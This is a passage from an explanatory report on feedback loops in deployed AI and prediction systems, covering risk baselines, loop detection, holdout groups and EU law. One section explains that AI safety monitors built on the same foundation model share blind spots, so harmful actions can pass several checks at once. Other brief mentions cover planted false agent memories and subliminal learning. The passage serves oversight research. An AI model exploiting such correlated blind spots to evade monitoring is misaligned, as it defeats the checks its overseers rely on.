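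Developers of the most capable AI models face a similar problem when they assess *marginal risk*, the risk that a new model adds to some baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. It is also often what matters for a single decision, since withholding a model may achieve little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use many baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises undetected.

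Using competitors' models as baselines can create a loop. If two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself 5% more risk than the other's latest release, the risk more than doubles after 15 releases. Yet each company can truthfully report that its latest release added only 5%. GovAI says standards could also fall suddenly if one company lowers its safeguards and many others follow at once.

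A fixed limit prevents this kind of drift. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and the limit does not rise when a competitor builds a less safe aircraft. A baseline from before modern AI also stays fixed, but *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify whether they use such a baseline or one that includes existing AI models. Comparing each release with the previous version is still a good way to find sudden faults, and it is safe over many releases if developers also limit the total change.

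### Agreement between sources

People often trust a claim more when several sources agree on it. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of three sources judges it correctly 80% of the time. If the sources are independent and all three call it true, the probability that it is true is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 = 98.5%

If two of the sources copied the third, their agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80%. Often nobody knows which case applies. The last column of the table assumes a 50% chance that the sources are independent and a 50% chance that all of them copied one original.

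| Sources that all call the claim true | Independent | All copied from one | Even chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 80% | 86% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 80% | 82% |

In the last column, ten agreeing sources are weaker evidence than three. Ten independent sources that are each wrong 20% of the time would rarely all agree, so complete agreement suggests they copied.

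Feedback loops produce copies that can look like separate sources. In the agent-memory experiments, a few planted false records could lead to many more that agreed with them. Text from one model can also reach several later models through the web, and those models may repeat the same error.

Agreement between safety monitors is weaker evidence of safety when the monitors share blind spots. If two monitoring models each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same actions, 10% get past both, and the second monitor catches nothing the first one missed. Kolt and colleagues warn that failures may be correlated among systems built on the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt for many purposes. Using one AI model to check another is therefore less reassuring if both were built on the same foundation model or learned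 from each other's outputs.

Agreement between sources remains strong evidence that an answer is correct when the sources reached it separately. Developers can check whether they did by using cases where the correct answer is known. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and 8% of harmful actions get past both, the second monitor adds little, even if a different company made it.

### From one system to a society

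Safety tests usually examine one system and assume that its surroundings stay the same. That assumption can be reasonable for one copy of the system but wrong for a million. An AI assistant that helps one citizen write a comment on a proposed law causes no problem, but if assistants write a hundred thousand comments, the office that has to read them may be unable to respond, even though each assistant did what its user wanted.

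Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, uses this kind of case to argue that alignment, meaning acting in accordance with human intentions or values, does not carry over from individual systems to groups. Großmann cites an experiment in which AI agents conformed to one another until the group moved towards the opposite of its members' default opinion. In another, organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents did, but followed ethical principles less well. Großmann acknowledges that neither study established that the agents were fully aligned to begin with. Better tests of single agents might therefore have found some of the problems.

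Answers that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. A hacking group facing unfamiliar software might ask an AI system to explain its design, interpret its logs and adapt some existing code. Each request may be acceptable, but together the answers could enable an attack the group would otherwise have abandoned. A test that scores one answer at a time would miss this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their tests of frontier models, as the tests cannot measure the cumulative effect of repeated AI assistance over long periods.

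*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to whole economies and states. These institutions serve people partly because they need human work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. If AI replaced most human work, people would lose wages, and with them much of their influence as workers and consumers. Companies that profited could use their wealth to push laws and culture towards more automation. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to represent its citizens.

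None of these steps requires an AI system to disobey anyone. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, and that humanity could permanently lose control of its future. The first conclusion is much easier to support, because one case of well-behaved systems together causing serious harm would be enough. The second also requires that AI compete with people at nearly all kinds of work and that voting, law and redistribution fail to compensate. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome in which people stay wealthy through investments or a basic income but have less say in how the economy develops. They do not measure how strong the loops between the economy, culture and the state are.

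The best reply to these arguments is that one-way tests are still useful for finding faults, even if they are not sufficient. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small study with manual checks, found that some newer Claude models failed coding tasks that earlier versions had handled. One database function passed every test and then failed a security check the next day under the same model name. A loop undermines a failed test less than a passed one, because a fault found before deployment will usually remain afterwards, while a pass may depend on conditions that deployment changes.

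Many loops are also weak, as the one in Wisconsin's schools appears to be, and Farina and Perdomo argue that common training methods help keep stronger ones from growing out of control. Developers can also measure again after deployment and use the new data as the baseline for the next test. These measurements should change their estimate of the risk but not the amount of risk they allow, or gradual drift would return.

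This reply works well for a hospital model whose effects appear within months and which the hospital can withdraw. It works less well for changes that take decades or that weaken the people who would have to respond. Monitoring might detect that citizens were losing influence, but by then they might have less power to act. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) therefore proposes that safety reviews assess whether an AI system improves or weakens an institution's ability to correct its errors. For example, if doctors stop making their own prognoses because a model is usually right, the hospital loses an independent opinion that could have exposed the model's mistakes.

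## How can a loop be detected and weakened?

Measurements taken after deployment can show that something has changed, but not whether the model caused the change. A hospital's patients may be getting older, or a lender's customers poorer, for reasons unrelated to the model's predictions. Often, no amount of data from a single deployed model is enough to identify the cause.

### Why one model's log is not enough

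Suppose a lender uses one feature, x, to predict its loss on each loan. Before deployment the loss was always 2x, so the trained model predicts p = 2x. The lender then charges more interest when p is high, which makes default more likely, and the loss becomes

y = 2x + 0.5p

Every loan in the new log has y = 3x. The table shows three explanations that fit this log perfectly, and what each implies if the lender switches to a model that predicts p = x.

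| Explanation | Loss in the log, where p = 2x | Loss under the new model, where p = x |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions have no effect: y = 3x | 3x | 3x |
| Predictions have some effect: y = 2x + 0.5p | 3x | 2.5x |
| Only predictions matter: y = 1.5p | 3x | 1.5x |

Logging more loans would not help, because x and p always move together. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove more generally that if a model always gives the same prediction for the same features, the effect of its predictions cannot be identified from its log without further assumptions.

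Ignoring this can make forecasts worse. In a test on US Census data with a simulated effect of predictions on income, a model that received the old predictions as an extra input attributed income entirely to them, as in the last row of the table. It then performed worse under a new predictor than a model trained without the old predictions.

Comparing predictions over time has a similar flaw. A classifier will probably score a web page about an election as news both today and tomorrow, whether or not today's score affects tomorrow's.

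### Adding a little noise

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) proposes a way to separate the two. Its example is a search engine that features results its classifier scores as "newsy". Featured results get more clicks, and the classifier treats clicks as a sign of news, so a high score can raise the next score. Engineers could look for this loop by switching off the featuring rule, but in a large system many classifiers feed into each other and nobody knows all the routes feedback can take.

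Instead, the engineers add a small random number to each score before the system uses it. They then check whether the next scores rise and fall with these random numbers. Nothing else in the world is related to the noise, so if the next scores respond to it, there must be a loop. If the response is linear, its strength is

b = Cov(next score, noise) / Var(noise)

If adding 0.1 to today's score raises tomorrow's by 0.03 on average, b is 0.3. Here b is the same as the multiplier a in the jazz-feed rule, so a linear loop that acts from one period to the next is damping if b is between −1 and 1.

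The standard error of the estimate is about s/(σ√n), where s is the standard deviation of the next scores, σ is that of the noise, and n is the number of scores. With s = 1, σ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, it is 0.1, which is small enough to detect a b of 0.3 but not one of 0.05. If engineers halve the noise, they need four times as many scores for the same precision. They can gain precision by first subtracting the part of tomorrow's score that today's score predicts. If that part accounts for three-quarters of the variance, the standard error halves.

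Wager and colleagues tried the method on historical logs from a classifier in a working search engine. They used half of about 100,000 data points to fit the classifier and planted a loop in the other half with about six rules, such as raising one of a page's features in the next period if the feature was already high and the page's score was above 50%. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, enough to move a score of 50% to about 52.5%. Over five simulated periods, the method recovered the approximate shape of the planted effect, including a jump at 50%, although the researchers had specified where to look for a jump. The pilot shows that small noise can reveal a loop in realistic data, but it did not test whether the live search engine had one.

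The method cannot detect an effect that is the same for every score, because changing the score then makes no difference. It is also slow when the loop is slow, as in Wisconsin's schools, where noise added to an eighth-grader's score would take years to reach a new model.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) describes a more disruptive test called CheckerBoard. It divides the values of a feature into bands and ignores the model, instead assigning predictions to the bands in an alternating pattern. After a set time, it changes the pattern. If cases become more common in the bands where they are predicted, and the increase moves to the new bands when the pattern changes, the predictions are causing the shift. A shift with another cause, such as an ageing population, would not follow the pattern. But the test deliberately makes many wrong predictions, which Fybish and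 Susnjak note may be infeasible or unethical.

### When existing data are enough

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which analysts can use a log to find the effect of predictions without a new experiment. In one, the predictions already contain randomness, perhaps because developers added noise to protect privacy. Similar people then receive different predictions, and analysts can compare their outcomes. The comparison covers only predictions that the model in use at the time had some chance of making.

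A model can also be more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose the lender's model predicts p = x² + x, while the loss is still 2x + 0.5p. The log then shows

y = 2.5x + 0.5x²

If the direct effect of x on losses is linear, the curvature must come from the predictions, and its size implies that their effect is 0.5. If the direct effect is also curved, the analyst will wrongly attribute that curvature to the model.

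In the remaining situation, a cutoff determines who gets the label, as in the Wisconsin study. Comparing people just above and just below the cutoff gives a good estimate of the label's effect near it. Extending that estimate to everyone else requires assuming that the effects of the label and of people's features add together.

In further tests on the Census data, with 200,000 examples each, models that used the old predictions as an input could forecast outcomes under a new predictor about as well as models trained directly on data from that predictor. This was true under all three conditions. But the researchers simulated the response to predictions, so their assumptions held by design. The method assumes that predictions don't change people's features or affect their friends and neighbours, and real predictions may do either.

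### Leaving some people outside the loop

A hospital can cut the arrow from prediction to treatment for a randomly chosen *holdout group* by not showing doctors these patients' risk scores. Doctors treat the group according to normal best practice, and the hospital trains the next score on the patients' outcomes. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large the group should be.

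Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute, because doctors may have left them untreated for good reasons that the records don't show. A model that stops changing when it is retrained is not a substitute either. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. Retraining might settle on a score of 30%, which is accurate if the patient gets half the full treatment but leads doctors to treat too little.

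A larger group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more people without the current one. Let k be the cost of leaving one person out. If a score trained on n people has errors that cost each of the other patients about c/n, the total cost in a large population of N is roughly

kn + cN/n

This is lowest at n = √(cN/k), so a population four times as large needs a holdout group only twice as large.

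Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply a more detailed version to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A score identifies women at high risk, who can then take aspirin to reduce that risk. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout group has 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6%. A second estimation method gives 13,313. The expected number of cases is almost the same either way, 8,172 or 8,164, so the exact size matters little. These figures are calculated from published statistics and synthetic data because the patient data behind the original score are not public.

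The main practical weakness is that doctors may learn which factors the score uses and apply them to patients who have no score. Assigning different doctors to each group would reduce this problem, unless doctors move between groups and keep the habit.

### The ethics of withholding a prediction

Women in the holdout group face a higher risk of pre-eclampsia. The study's estimates put that risk at between 2.2% and 2.35% without the score, and its totals imply about 2.04% with it. Among 10,271 women, the difference comes to between 15 and 35 extra cases. The women in the holdout group would not benefit from the improved score in the same pregnancy, because it arrives too late.

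Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding the score from some patients can still be the ethical choice, because the alternatives spread errors over everyone. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that in a large enough population, using a holdout group does less total harm than either never updating the model or retraining it on treated patients. A lower total does not show that it is fair to impose the harm on particular people, and the researchers accept that their argument fails where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable. Withholding the score is easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where a missed prediction does little harm.

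The harm from withholding a prediction also depends on whether the prediction helps. If Wisconsin withheld the high-risk label from 1,000 students near the cutoff, the central estimate is that 48 fewer would graduate, but the data are consistent with no loss. Withholding a prediction from a random group is also a good way to find out whether it helps.

### Randomising what people see

A recommender can weaken the effect of its own rankings on its log by filling some slots at random. In the earlier music service example, a small early lead gave song A nearly all of the 100 daily slots. If the service splits ten of those slots evenly, A still ends up with about 95. More than half the slots would have to be random before the lead disappeared.

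The random slots are more useful as a source of information. Song B now gets about five slots a day, or 150 a month, enough to estimate its play rate to within about 8 percentage points. A service that ranked songs by plays per slot could then see that the two songs were about equally popular. The browser extension in the Google experiment used the same principle when it rearranged results at random.

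Randomised exposure gives people some worse recommendations. The harm would be much greater in lending, where a random prediction could mean a random interest rate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently rules this out for lenders. Randomised exposure also can't undo changes in people. If the service has already led its listeners to prefer pop, pop will do well in the random slots too.

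### Keeping old data and recording where new data came from

A model's outputs can't affect data saved from before its deployment, so using that data to train its successor keeps that part of the training set out of the loop. In the model-collapse experiment with linear regression, the error stayed bounded when the original data was kept, but not when it was discarded. Saved data costs little to keep, but it goes out of date. In a simulation by Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, a risk score that was never updated did steadily worse as the population changed, though a score retrained on treated patients did much worse still.

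Old data may also reflect the effects of treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that some women in the original pre-eclampsia data may already have taken aspirin because their doctors were worried about them. Those records would then understate the risk of pre-eclampsia without treatment.

*Provenance records* show where each piece of data came from, such as which model wrote a text or what prediction a patient's doctor saw. They do not weaken a loop by themselves, but developers can use them to decide which data to remove, reweight or analyse separately. For example, a word filter cannot stop subliminal learning, but developers could exclude the data if a record showed that a closely related model wrote it.

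For predictions about people, the most useful record is the prediction itself. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that public datasets rarely include it, though all three of their methods need it. In the Census tests, the old predictions improved forecasts when their effect was identifiable and made them worse when it was not. Keeping such records also means storing more information about individuals. For text, the most common failure is losing the label, as when someone copies a chatbot's answer onto a website without saying where it came from.

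### Updating less often or in smaller steps

If each update multiplies a disturbance by 1.1, weekly updates multiply it by about 142 in a year, and monthly updates by about 3. Updating less often therefore gives people more time to notice a problem. But the loop still amplifies the disturbance, and each round may amplify it more because users have longer to react to each model.

Developers can also take smaller steps. Suppose retraining multiplies the distance from the fixed point by a, and the developer moves only a share s of the way from the old model to the retrained one. The multiplier becomes

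1 − s + sa

Smaller steps can stop a loop from overshooting, but they can't stop one that reinforces itself in one direction. When the multiplier a is −1.1, full updates overshoot by more each time. Half-steps change the multiplier to −0.05, and the loop settles almost at once. When a is 1.1, half-steps only reduce the multiplier to 1.05, so the disturbance still grows, but more slowly.

Gradual updates also make the next model's effects easier to predict. When outcomes respond linearly to predictions with strength α, and developers measure squared error, a model trained on the old data has an extra expected error of α²d² after the switch, where d² is the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. Halving d cuts this extra error to a quarter. In a test with 5,000 examples, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that forecasts of a new model's effects became worse and less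 reliable as its predictions moved further from the old ones. They recommend gradual updates for this reason.

Slow updating leaves known faults in use for longer. Fybish and Susnjak report that whether to update after every data point or wait for several depends on how strongly predictions affect the data and how much each deployment costs.

### Checking against something outside the loop

Outside verification adds information that the system did not produce. It can stop an error from returning as training data or memory. For example, agents that stored only results matching an answer key outperformed agents that stored everything. Outside verification can also show that a system works less well than its users believe. Liu and colleagues' review of prediction in social systems describes a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. External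 evaluations found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

An outside check works only if the loop has not already shaped the evidence that the check uses. An independent evaluator who measured only the AUC of the radiotherapy model would have found an improvement while more patients died. To detect the harm, the evaluator would have to compare survival with and without the model, ideally in a randomised trial, which is expensive and again means withholding the model from some patients. A check can also fail when the checker shares the system's errors, which might happen if both are AI models built on the same foundation model.

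### What European law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, which it describes as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must also address any remaining loops with suitable measures.

The rule covers only high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. High-risk systems include AI for certain uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The rule does not cover a typical music recommender, even one that retrains every ten minutes. The article does not specify whether a system "continues to learn" if its weights stay fixed but it writes to its own memory, or if its developer replaces it once a year with a model trained on newer records.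 The same article also requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems.

The rule does not apply yet. High-risk obligations were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published that July, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

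No published European standard yet specifies what developers must do about loops. A system that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, Germany's standards institute, still lists the part titled "Accuracy and robustness" as a draft.
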